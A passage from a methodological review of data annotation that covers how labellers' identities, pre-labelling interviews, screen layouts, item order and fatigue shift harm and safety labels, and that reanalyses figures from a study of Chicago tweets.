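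Language models could supply some of the ratings more cheaply. SCRIBE combines the answers of four open models, released in 2023 and 2024, to the same questions. Its scores were about a point lower than people's on average, but their correlation with the human averages reached 75% to 81% of the highest value that the noise in the human ratings would allow. However, an average reading is little help for finding out how one neighbourhood differs from everyone else. A model also wrote the test sentences to make the shift obvious, and real posts are seldom so clear. Ratings of separate words also don't add up to the meaning of a post. Everyone might give the same ratings to "miss", "you" and "bro" and still disagree about whether the caption was mocking.

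### Linking a judgment to the labeller's life

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, object to filtering out workers with strong opinions because this filtering assumes that labels can mirror reality. They would rather know where a judgment came from. Their method, reflexive annotating, adapts a practice from feminist theory and social science in which researchers examine how their own position affects their conclusions. They tried it with 30 online workers and interviewed five of them for an hour each.

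The workers first wrote down their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how each had helped or hindered them in areas such as work and education. Next, they rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had seemed fair or unfair, linked each passage to one or more parts of their identity, and explained the link. The form listed 11 parts of identity, including class, religion and native language, and workers could add their own.

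Some answers reveal readings that a demographic questionnaire would have missed. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". A white woman took this to mean that she was not pretty enough. One Black woman said that the line made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another objected that the advertisement treated non-white skin as inferior. The two Black women reacted in opposite ways, but they would look the same in a dataset that recorded only race and gender.

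People also mentioned different parts of their identity depending on the text. The woman who objected to the beauty advertisement linked that judgment to her ethnicity, but linked her criticism of the job advertisement to her gender. A dataset that lists only fixed characteristics for each labeller cannot record which one the labeller linked to each judgment.

Reflection led some people to reconsider. One worker rated the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers would exclude people who had learned the language fluently. Because she gave her rating before her explanation, the record preserves both her first judgment and her second thoughts, much as CASM does. Her rating isn't quite a baseline reading, however, because she had already spent time thinking about how her ethnicity and gender had affected her life, which would make many people more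 alert to discrimination.

Workers also had trouble with the form. One wrote about people who could not afford luxury products but tagged the passage with her gender instead of her class. Another highlighted a passage about women's input but didn't say she approved of it, because she thought this was obvious. The Chicago domain experts had also left out the obvious. An interviewee trying to decide which part of her identity had mattered said, "I presume it's gender. Would age come into it?" She may have been choosing a plausible answer from the list instead of remembering what had influenced her.

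The method is slow and can be upsetting. Workers took 32 minutes on average to judge two texts, which at £9 an hour comes to nearly £5 per worker. One found it emotional to remember childhood experiences, another felt guilty about advantages she had as a white person, and a third hesitated to share personal details until she learned that the platform would protect her data. Several gave very brief or irrelevant answers. Arzberger and colleagues interpret some of these as deliberate withdrawal, though workers in a hurry would give similar answers. They also warn that combining personal details could identify an unnamed worker.

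The study had no comparison group that rated the texts without reflecting, so it can't show whether reflection changed people's ratings overall, let alone improved them. The researchers also filled both texts with cues about fairness to give people something to discuss. Most items in a large dataset would offer much less to discuss, and asking for a personal explanation of every one would probably produce a lot of invented answers.

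### Working out a labeller's rules from past labels

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, are sceptical about asking people to explain their decisions, citing psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached them. They instead fit a small model, which they call an annotator policy model, to each person's existing labels and inspect it to see what rules the person seems to follow. This requires no extra questions for the annotators.

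The model needs a vocabulary of concepts. To build one, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o go through a dataset of chatbot conversations and list words and phrases relevant to safety. They merged related entries, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", and ended up with 483 concepts. Software then marked which concepts were present in each text, about ten on average. The remaining step was to find a simple link between these concepts and one labeller's answers of "safe" or "unsafe". In one version, every concept in a text can add to a score:

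score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃

Each c is 1 if the text contains that concept and 0 if it does not. The weights, w, can't be negative, so a concept can only make a text seem less safe. The starting value, b, comes out negative, so a text with no worrying concepts counts as safe. The model predicts "unsafe" if the total is high enough. The other version is a list of rules, each naming one or more concepts, and it predicts "unsafe" if a text contains every concept in at least one rule.

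The researchers checked the method mainly on five language models acting as labellers. The policy models correctly predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels on texts they had not seen. The lists of rules were less successful at finding unsafe texts. They found 78% of the texts that one labeller had called unsafe, but only 47% of those that another had.

The researchers ran two further checks on whether the rules were correct. First, they told GPT-4o to label texts while treating weapons as safe, and then to label texts while treating drugs as safe. The policy models correctly showed that the first invented labeller objected to drugs and the second to weapons. The researchers also took texts that a labeller had called unsafe and had GPT-4o edit out the concepts that seemed responsible. In most cases the labeller's new answer matched the prediction. However, some edits did little more than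 add a disclaimer, which makes them a weaker test.

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. According to the fitted rules, some objected whenever the user said something harmful, even if the reply was harmless. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

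The researchers treat the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as gaps in the instructions. That is plausible, but the labels can't confirm it. A rater could understand the instructions and still think a polite reply to an abusive user was harmful. The paper acknowledges that its models show what people disagree about "but not why".

Using such models in place of baseline readings has a more basic problem. The concepts are meant to be plain facts about a text, such as the mention of a weapon, so that labellers differ only in how much weight they give those facts. With the hand sign, the labellers disagree about the fact itself. If the software recorded "gang sign", it would record the same concept for the labeller who saw a threat and the one who saw mourning. The second labeller's model would then make that labeller appear highly tolerant of gang signs, even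 though they had not seen a show of gang allegiance.

### Past labels or demographics?

A person's past labels might predict their next label better than age, gender, race and education do. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five collections of labels covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Together, the collections contained 147,297 labels from 2,614 people in the United States. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the label a particular person would give a particular text. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received these four demographic characteristics, an identification number for the person, or both.

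During training the model can learn how labeller 72 tends to answer, even though the number itself is meaningless. When the model predicted how labellers it had already seen would label new texts, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and the number improved them much more. Including demographics alongside the number made no real difference. The gain did not require a large record of each person, since labellers in four of the five collections had given an average of only about 40 to 50 labels each.

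The result was quite different for people who were not in the training data. Their numbers were new to the model and so could not help, but demographics barely helped either. If the model had learned how older women, for example, tend to judge politeness, it should have been able to apply this to an older woman who was not in the training data.

A further analysis explains the contradiction. The model had mainly used demographics to identify individuals. Most of the gain from demographics came from people whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data, because for them the four characteristics worked as another identification number. There was no consistent improvement for people with common combinations.

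Orlikowski and colleagues mention a conflicting study from 2023, in which demographics improved predictions, while identification numbers gave worse results than the text alone. They suspect that the datasets or the models' design could explain the difference. Their own experiments mainly used one fairly small model and only four characteristics, so a stronger model or more relevant information about people might do better.

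Statistical work on safety ratings also finds that demographics have a real but small effect. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed eight datasets that recorded where raters came from as well as their demographics. Their starting model splits each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + rater's tendency + item's tendency + remainder

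The researchers then added demographics to the model, and these explained 5.25% of the variation between raters on average. When they instead added cultural zones (groups of countries with similar answers in a worldwide survey of values), these explained 5.08%. Each addition improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets.

These percentages may understate how much background affects the way people read particular items. The rater's tendency in the equation is a single number that describes each person's severity. Two groups could be equally severe overall but read a few posts in opposite ways, which would hardly affect this number. In the same datasets, Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of items would probably pass as safe if too few raters came from the cultures that find them unsafe. Recruiting people from varied backgrounds is therefore worthwhile, even though background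 poorly predicts each person's ratings. A project can measure severity more directly by having every labeller rate a set of reference examples.

Past labels are the better predictor for labellers a project already knows. However, the model that recognises labeller 72 may predict that this person will call the hand sign a threat without showing what they think it means. An annotator policy model at least produces rules that people can read. Both models need past labels, so the project will have to ask new labellers how they read the content.

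### The five methods compared

| Method | Timing | Cost | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written interpretation | Beside the label, though it could easily come first | A phrase for each item, and someone's time to compare the phrases | What one labeller takes one item to mean | The labeller may write it to justify a label they have already chosen |
| Opinion survey | Before or after labelling | One question for each topic | The labeller's position on the topic | A position on a topic is not a reading of an item |
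| Word ratings | Separate from labelling | About 15 cents a rating, with 14 to 29 ratings for each item | What a word suggests to a group on average, alone and in context | Too unreliable for individuals, and can miss the meaning of a whole post |
| Reflexive annotating | Before and after each judgment | 32 minutes for two texts, with some emotional strain and risk to privacy | The experiences that a labeller connects with a judgment | People may choose a plausible explanation that is not the real one |
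| Annotator policy model | After labelling | No extra time from labellers, but it needs many labels from each | Which features of a text go with a person's labels | Assumes that everyone sees the same features in a text |

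## Does asking labellers about their experience first change their labels?

The trial of reflexive annotating had no comparison group, so it could not show whether thinking about your own life changes how you label. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested this in *Activating the Annotator*, using a control group. One group talked about their experiences before labelling ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender, while the control group labelled the posts without talking first. The interviewed group saw more harm in the posts and, by most measures, agreed less with one another.

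A first reading is a neutral baseline only if nothing earlier in the task has biased it. If a short conversation can change labels, a project has to check what else might change them.

### How the interview works

The procedure is called AXLE, short for Axis-guided eXperience ELicitation.

1. The labeller reports any connection to the topic and reads a neutral story of 80 to 150 words. In the immigration story, two crowds gather outside a town hall meeting about temporary housing for undocumented migrants.
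2. A language model interviews the labeller for up to five turns. It picks out the most specific or emotional detail in the first answer and asks how it connects to the labeller's own history. Later questions move on to other parts of life, from a hidden list of seven that includes class, language, disability and closeness to the people most affected. The model must never name the list. If an answer has 12 words or fewer, it stays on the subject and asks for a concrete memory.
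3. The model writes a first-person summary of at least 120 words. Its instructions are to keep the labeller's own words and add nothing. The labeller then reviews the summary.
4. The labeller judges ten posts, with the summary available on the same screen. For each post, they rate the harm from 1 to 5, choose the group it targets, explain their reading in at least 50 words, and rate from 1 to 5 how relevant their identity or experience felt.

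The control group used the same labelling screens without the story, interview or summary, and reported their connection to the topic only afterwards. They still had some prompting, because both groups saw instructions on every post inviting them to say in their explanation whether their identity, beliefs, values or experience had affected their reading.

The 104 participants lived in the United States or Canada and came from Prolific, an online research platform. Sixty had the interview and 44 did not. According to the platform's screening questions, half of each group had experience relevant to their topic, meaning they had migrated, belonged to a minority religion, or were women or members of a sexual or gender minority. Each person labelled ten posts on one topic, which gave 1,040 ratings of 30 posts.

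All the posts were synthetic. Munir and colleagues wanted posts that looked harmless at first, contained no slurs, echoed the language of exclusionary groups, and might mean something different to a reader from the targeted group. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how much the interview would change labels on ordinary posts.

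### More harm and less agreement

| | Interview | No interview | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 | .029 |
| Felt relevance of identity (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 | .041 |
| Entropy of the harm ratings for each post | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits | .011 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .066 | .111 | not reported |

The effect on harm ratings is moderate. If you picked one person at random from each group, the interviewed person would have the higher average harm rating about 62% of the time. The statistical evidence for this effect is fairly weak. Harm and felt relevance were the two main outcomes, and neither result would be significant after a standard correction for testing two outcomes, which would lower the threshold from .05 to .025.

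The difference in felt relevance is also somewhat inflated. Immigration posts felt more relevant than the others even without an interview, and a larger share of the interviewed people labelled them (36 of 60, compared with 20 of 44 controls). Giving the topics the same weight in both groups reduces the difference from 0.41 to about 0.33 but barely changes the harm ratings.

Entropy measures how widely people's labels spread over the available choices. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of labellers who choose each of the five grades, then:

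entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₅ log₂ p₅)

A grade that nobody chooses adds nothing. Here is how it works for ten labellers:

| Not harmful | Likely not harmful | Ambiguous | Likely harmful | Clearly harmful | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.32 bits |

Entropy measures how much labellers' ratings vary, but not how far apart they are on the scale. An even split between two grades has an entropy of 1 bit whether the grades are neighbours or at opposite ends. The version of alpha used in this study does take distance into account. The average entropy of 2.05 bits is equivalent to an even spread over 4.1 grades, and 1.88 bits to 3.7. Both groups used most of the scale, and the interview spread their ratings a little further.

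Small groups tend to understate entropy because some of the rarer choices fail to turn up. The Miller-Madow correction adds back roughly what is missing:

correction in bits = (grades used − 1) / (2 × number of labellers × ln 2)

If people use all five grades, the measured entropy on an immigration post is too low by 0.08 bits for the 36 interviewed labellers and by 0.14 bits for the 20 controls. On the ten immigration posts, the larger group would therefore show about 0.06 bits more entropy even if both groups had the same underlying spread. The other 20 posts had 12 labellers in each group, so they need no adjustment. Averaged over all 30 posts, this effect accounts for about 0.02 bits of the 0.17-bit difference.

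A more serious problem is that the same people rated all ten posts on a topic. The entropy test treats the 30 posts as independent, but one unusually severe labeller in a group of 12 can widen the spread of labels on all ten, so the result is less certain than its p-value of .011 suggests. Alpha didn't change consistently either, falling from .103 to .001 for religion and from .130 to .031 for gender but rising from .082 to .096 for immigration, which had more than half of the participants.

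The immigration posts also served as the pilot. Munir and colleagues settled the rules for the interview and the summary while collecting those data, so only the 24 interviewed people in the other two topics definitely had the finished version. The finished version may lower agreement even though the early one did not, but with 12 interviewed people per topic, the difference between topics could just as well be chance.

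The gender posts are the best evidence that an interview can draw out different readings. Their average harm rating barely changed (2.94 without the interview and 2.88 with it), but their entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. Some people apparently became more worried by these posts and others less. For the religion posts, average harm rose from 2.53 to 3.33 and the spread changed little. But there were only six posts of each kind, and Munir and colleagues present these results only as description.

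### People without the relevant experience

The interview raised ratings more among people who had not been recruited for relevant experience. Their harm ratings were 0.40 higher with the interview than without it, compared with 0.28 higher for people recruited for their experience. Ratings of how relevant the posts felt to them were 0.51 and 0.31 higher, respectively. With an interview, the first group found the posts about as relevant to themselves (3.19) as the experienced group did without one (3.20).

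Munir and colleagues conclude that positionality behaves more like a state that a task can activate than a fixed attribute. The screening questions covered one part of life for each topic and the interview covered seven, so the interview could find experiences the screening had missed. The researchers also studied 240 written explanations by 24 participants. People recruited as inexperienced mentioned their background in 48.3% of their explanations after an interview and in 10.0% without one. Some of them cited their class or the region where they grew up to explain how they read a post about gender.

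Less interesting explanations are possible. The interviewer had just spent several turns asking about these parts of people's lives, and people then had to say on the form whether any of them had mattered. They may have mentioned their home town, for example, just to be polite. Two of the 12 interviewed people in this sample ended all ten explanations with the same sentence. The groups were also not cleanly separated, since seven of the 52 supposedly inexperienced people reported direct personal experience of the topic. Finally, a difference of 0.40 is not much larger than one of 0.28, and the published tests on harm ratings check each difference separately, without testing whether one is larger than the other.

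Still, the explanations suggest that the interview did more than make people talk about themselves. Of the explanations that applied a theme from the summary to the post, 72.7% also relied on the labeller's own experience, group membership or familiarity with a way of talking. Among explanations with no visible connection to the summary, the figure was 30.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the control group's 20.8%. Most of the interviewed people wrote explanations of both kinds. A memory seems to have affected people's responses only to the posts it fit.

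Recruiting people for their experience made no detectable difference to harm ratings (p = .61). This is surprising because the posts were designed to read differently to people with direct experience. The screening may have been too crude to find the right people, or the posts may not divide readers as the researchers expected.

### Priming or pleasing the researchers

An interview could raise harm ratings in at least two ways. It might bring back memories that change how a post reads, which psychologists call priming. Or participants might guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Munir and colleagues accept that some of the increase in felt relevance is probably a demand effect, because the interviewed group knew the study was about lived experience. They think the entropy result is evidence against a demand effect in the harm ratings,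 since people who were all trying to please the researchers would have moved towards a shared answer.

That argument assumes everyone tries equally hard to please. Suppose ten people would all have rated a post "likely not harmful", for an entropy of 0. After an interview, five of them sense that they are supposed to find more harm and raise their rating by one grade. Entropy rises to 1 bit, although nobody has read the post differently.

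The overall figures are compatible with something like this. Without an interview, 23.2% of ratings were "not harmful" and 9.5% were "clearly harmful". With an interview, both figures were 17.3%. A general shift towards higher harm ratings can make a lopsided set of ratings more even, and so raise its entropy, whatever caused the shift.

Research in other fields suggests that demand effects are usually small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants deliberate cues about the expected result. On average, the cues moved answers in the expected direction by 0.21 standard deviations, though the effect varied between studies. The interview's effect on harm ratings is about 0.45 standard deviations if people's average ratings follow a bell curve, so a typical demand effect could account for nearly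 half of it. But there may have been no demand effect. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports that telling some of 2,254 Prolific participants the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study but not their behaviour or judgments. However, reading a sentence about a hypothesis is a much weaker experience than discussing your life for several turns, so these experiments don't settle whether the interview had a demand effect.

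de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose deliberately telling participants what the researchers expect, to measure how much this can change their responses. In a labelling study, researchers could tell some participants that they expected high harm ratings and others that they expected low ones. If even these open hints hardly changed the ratings, the subtler hints in an interview probably wouldn't either.

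A third group that had an equally long talk about something else, such as their commute, would also provide a fairer comparison. The control group had nothing in place of the interview, so the increase might come from the story alone or from having any thoughtful conversation before starting work.

The researchers checked 12 of the summaries against the conversation, and five contained at least one thing the participant's answers didn't support. The labellers had a chance to review these summaries, but some may still have judged posts with a language model's additions in mind.

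For baseline readings, it matters little whether the cause is priming or a demand effect, because either way the interviewed labeller's answer is not the one they would have given to the post alone. Someone who wants a dataset to reflect lived experience may welcome that, but the baseline reading still has to come before the interview. AXLE compares different people and has no such reading, so we don't know how any interviewed labeller would have read the posts before being interviewed.

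### Screens and order

Labels can also shift by a similar amount even when labellers aren't asked about their lives. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Prolific workers label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five screen layouts, all with the same definitions.

| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
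|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest and lowest shares differ by about seven percentage points for each label. In the AXLE study, the share of "clearly harmful" ratings was about eight points higher in the interviewed group. The measures are different, but a change in labels of this size does not prove that people are drawing on lived experience.

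People used the "hate speech" and "offensive" labels least often when both were on one screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. It may also be the easiest to rush, because someone who has ticked "offensive" can move on without considering hate speech, whereas a separate screen requires an answer. In the layouts where people went through all the tweets twice, each label was less common when it came second, which suggests fatigue.

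A project can't simply correct for the layout, because its effect varies between experiments. Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment from 2022 in which labellers marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when the task was on a single screen, and 34% to 35% when it was split over two. In their own experiment, splitting the task raised the share of offensive labels.

The layout also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. The models trained on one-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language, with an accuracy of 77.2% averaged over the two classes, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others.

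People may respond to layouts differently from AI labellers, although testing on AI would be cheaper. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. Asking for the offensive-language and hate-speech labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about six percentage points, but raised it by nearly three for the models. Among comparable designs, the models' label rates varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech.

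The order of the items matters too. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that labellers became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. A labeller's first reading of an item can also depend on the items just before it. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one labeller noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise might have, though this is only one person's impression. Similarly, the hand sign might look more menacing after five photographs of guns than after five of birthday parties.

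Shuffling the posts separately for each labeller prevents any one order from favouring particular posts. It also makes two people's answers harder to compare, because they read the same post after different ones. Everyone in the AXLE study saw the posts in the same order, so the order can't explain the difference between the groups. But if the effect of the interview wore off over the ten posts, researchers could not distinguish this from differences between the early and late posts.

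### Changes in the labeller

The same person can also become tired, bored or upset during the work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled text in successive batches. At first they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average, but this rose to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. The increase was clear for two of them, and agreement fell most steeply in those later batches. This looks like people labelling with less attention, though runs of identical labels would also get longer if later batches contained more texts of the same kind.

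Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, are concerned with a more serious kind of change. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on people's choices between pairs of responses. The paper suggests that labellers under sustained strain, perhaps from reading about violence or self-harm, might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The effect on the whole dataset would be:

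average shift = share of labels given under strain × shift in those labels

If people gave 20% of the labels under strain, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, that response would be chosen 3 percentage points more often overall. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

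Those numbers are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no new data from labellers. Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from people who compare chatbot responses is limited. Their hypothesis can still be tested, because if it is right, labellers' preferences should drift as they see more distressing material. It would be weaker if the drift disappeared after accounting for changes in topic, instructions and the chatbot.

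Strain could easily distort a comparison between groups. Suppose one team of labellers has spent the morning on reports of abuse while another has been tagging restaurant reviews. Both then read the same posts, and the first team labels more of them as threats. An analyst who knew only that the teams came from different countries might attribute the difference to culture rather than strain.

The obvious check is to have people label some of the same items again. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported whether labellers agreed with their own earlier labels. One researcher they asked about the practice said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." Researchers also have no accepted rule for how long to wait before repeating an item. If the gap is too short, people remember their first answer, and if it is too long, their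 opinions may really have changed.

In one dataset that does include a second round, four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers, then returned two months later to assess the pooled labels and explanations. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, estimated how much of the variation in errors came from the item, the labeller and the occasion. Of the variation they could attribute to these three sources, about 80% came from the item, 13% from the labeller and 7% from the occasion. The occasion seems to matter a little even in a fairly dry task. But the second round asked people to assess answers rather than label afresh, so part of the 7% may come from the change of task.

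### What a neutral baseline requires

The easiest precaution is to ask labellers what a post means before asking anything about them. Questions about identity, experience and opinions can wait until the labels are finished, as they did for AXLE's control group. Labellers might then adjust what they report about themselves to fit their labels, but the questions won't have affected their first readings. The first-reading question should also be open and plain. "What do you take this post to mean?" is less leading than "Does anything about this post seem threatening?"

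Groups being compared should see the same screens and the same mix of items, in an order shuffled by the software, and work for similar lengths of time. The project should also record when each reading took place and what the labeller had read before it. Repeating perhaps one item in 20 would show how much each person's readings vary anyway. A difference between two groups means little if it is no larger than that variation.

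Testing whether an interview or a first-reading question changes labels takes more people than AXLE had. An experiment needs about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations. True effects are often smaller than the estimate from a small first study, and detecting a smaller effect would take several hundred people. The analysis should count people, not individual labels, and at least some of the posts should be real.

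None of this produces a reading free of all influence. Kern and colleagues don't treat any of their five layouts as the correct one, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one. Every baseline reading is taken on a particular form, at a particular point in the labeller's working day. Two sets of readings can be compared if those conditions match, so a project should publish the form along with the data.

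### The cost to labellers

The median AXLE session took 51.4 minutes, compared with 43.8 without the interview. At the study's pay of 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, the extra time costs roughly two dollars per person. Most of the session went on labelling, which took over three minutes a post in both groups, probably because of the compulsory 50-word explanations. Munir and colleagues calculate that interviewed people would make up the extra time after about 48 posts by working slightly faster, but the difference in speed was not statistically significant.

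The emotional strain on participants is harder to justify. Several described discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility, and then read posts that the researchers had designed to be plausibly hateful. People with the most relevant experience are likely to have the most painful memories. The researchers limited the interview to five turns, ended it gently and say they did not press people who gave brief answers about sensitive subjects. Yet the interviewer's published instructions require it to follow any short answer with a request for a concrete example or memory, with no exception for sensitive subjects, so even the answer "I'd rather not go into it" would trigger that request.

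Munir and colleagues suggest that a platform could interview each worker once per subject and reuse the summary in later tasks. One interview would then cover hundreds of posts, but the platform would hold a personal account of someone's worst experiences, and that person would see it again every time they worked on the subject. The interview is a poor choice for a project that only wants baseline readings, because it takes longer, may distress people and changes the readings themselves. A box for the first reading and an optional question about background at the end would take a few minutes and let people keep their memories private.

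## Which words and objects do two groups of labellers read differently?

Patton and colleagues compared how two social work students and two domain experts labelled the Chicago tweets. At least one expert saw aggression in 23.6% of the tweets, while at least one student saw it in only 6.7%. That gap is more than twice as large as the shift of about seven percentage points that a change of screen layout can cause. The researchers then tested which words and objects made disagreement more likely. This is an easy way to look for content that two groups may read differently, because it needs only the finished labels and a list of what each tweet contains.

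The two students and two experts all labelled the same tweets for aggression, loss and substance use. One student was African American and the other was white, and both were women in their early 20s. The experts, both African American, were a man in his early 20s from the community and a woman in her late 20s who worked for a local violence prevention organisation. The students had completed the project's training. The experts learned to use the software, but the researchers didn't tell them how to define the three labels, because they wanted to learn the experts' own definitions.

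### Label rate, disagreement and direction

Besides label rates, the comparison uses two main numbers. The disagreement rate is the share of tweets to which one side gives the label and the other does not. The direction of disagreement shows which side tends to give the label in those conflicts:

direction = (conflicts where only the second side gave the label − conflicts where only the first side did) / all conflicts

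A score of +1 means that the second side gave the label in every conflict, −1 means that the first side did, and 0 means an even split. The results for aggression were:

| First side and second side | Label rates | Disagreement rate | Direction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 and student 2 | 2.9% and 4.8% | 5.7% | +0.3 | 0.23 |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 13.4% and 20.3% | 13.4% | +0.5 | 0.54 |
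| Both students and both experts | 6.7% and 23.6% | 19.0% | +0.9 | 0.38 |

The researchers don't say how they merged two people's labels into a group's, but the figures fit a rule that a group gives a label if at least one member does. The share of tweets labelled by at least one of two people is half the sum of their two label rates and their disagreement rate. For the students, that is (2.9 + 4.8 + 5.7) / 2, or 6.7%.

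Adding 1 to the direction and dividing by 2 gives the share of conflicts between the groups in which the experts gave the label, so a direction of +0.9 means 95%. Multiplying the direction by the disagreement rate gives the gap between the two groups' label rates, because tweets that both groups labelled cancel out in the subtraction. Here, 0.9 × 19.0 is 17.1 percentage points, while the actual gap is 23.6 − 6.7, or 16.9. The difference comes from rounding the direction.

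These figures are enough to reconstruct roughly how the 1,849 tweets in the analysis divided (the researchers left out two with missing labels):

| | At least one expert saw aggression | Neither expert did |
|---|---|---|
| At least one student saw aggression | 104 | 20 |
| Neither student did | 332 | 1,393 |

The experts gave the aggression label to most of the tweets that the students had found aggressive, and to more than 300 others. The two groups used the loss label at similar rates (18.0% for the students and 19.9% for the experts), so the experts weren't simply more inclined to apply any label.

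The students disagreed on fewer tweets than the experts did, but their correlation was lower. The students rarely used the label, and agreed on only about 19 of the 124 tweets that either of them marked. The experts agreed on about 188 of 436 such tweets.

### A misprint in the substance use figures

The same arithmetic shows that the paper's merged label rate for substance use among the students, 12.6%, can't be right. The students' separate rates were 11.7% and 17.2%, and merging can't produce a rate below the higher of the two. They disagreed on 6.6% of tweets, so their merged rate should be just over 17.7%. Blandfort and colleagues separately report that at least one labeller marked substance use in 365 of the tweets, which also implies a rate of nearly 18% for the students.

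The printed figure and its confidence interval are identical to the first expert's, so someone probably copied them into the wrong row. Blandfort reprints the table unchanged in his dissertation. The experts' merged rate was 15.5%, so the error makes the students look less willing than the experts to label substance use, when they were slightly more willing.

### Which objects and words raised disagreement

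Patton and colleagues tested the 500 most common words and emojis, plus nine kinds of object that people had marked by hand in the images: handguns, long guns, hand gestures, joints, marijuana, money, tattoos, people, and lean (a drink made from soda and cough syrup). For each word or object, they compared the disagreement rate among the tweets that contained it with the rate for all tweets. They counted a difference as significant if the 99% confidence intervals around the two rates didn't overlap.

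Hand gestures and handguns had the clearest effects on disagreement about aggression:

| Tweets | Number | Students disagreed with each other | Experts disagreed with each other | The groups disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,849 | 5.7% | 13.4% | 19.0% |
| With a handgun | 164 | 36.6% | 25.0% | 44.5% |
| With a hand gesture | 572 | No significant change | 28.8% | 42.3% |

About 242 of the roughly 351 conflicts between the groups involved an image with a hand gesture. The groups disagreed on only 8.5% of the tweets without such an image.

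The students did not disagree significantly more often about images with hand gestures, and neither was significantly more likely to see aggression when an image contained one. A project that hired only students would therefore have had no sign that gestures mattered. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-experts would probably not have revealed this either. This is a strong argument for having people who know the community label at least part of the data.

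Handguns were different because the students also disagreed with each other about them. About 60 of the students' 105 conflicts over aggression involved an image with a handgun. In most of these, the same student saw aggression and the other did not, so a supervisor could have found this problem without any experts.

For substance use, the most important object was a joint. The groups disagreed on 6.2% of all tweets but 24.9% of those with a joint in the image. The direction also changed, from −0.4 to −0.9, so the students gave the label in about 95% of the conflicts over joints, compared with 70% of conflicts in general. The researchers report no other significant change in direction. Both groups could presumably see the joint. The project's definition of substance use included images that showed any drug except cigarettes and alcohol, and the students may have been following it. The experts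 had no such definition and may have thought a joint in someone's hand was too ordinary to be what the post was about.

One published score seems to contradict the claim that only joints changed the direction. For disagreements about aggression in 13 tweets with a respelled racial slur, the paper gives a direction of −0.8, which would mean that the students were the ones who found the tweets aggressive. This must be another misprint. A score of −0.8 would require eight tweets that neither expert labelled aggressive. The experts disagreed with each other on seven tweets, so at least one of them must have labelled each of those seven aggressive. The two sets can't overlap, so there would have to be at least 15 tweets, but there were only 13.

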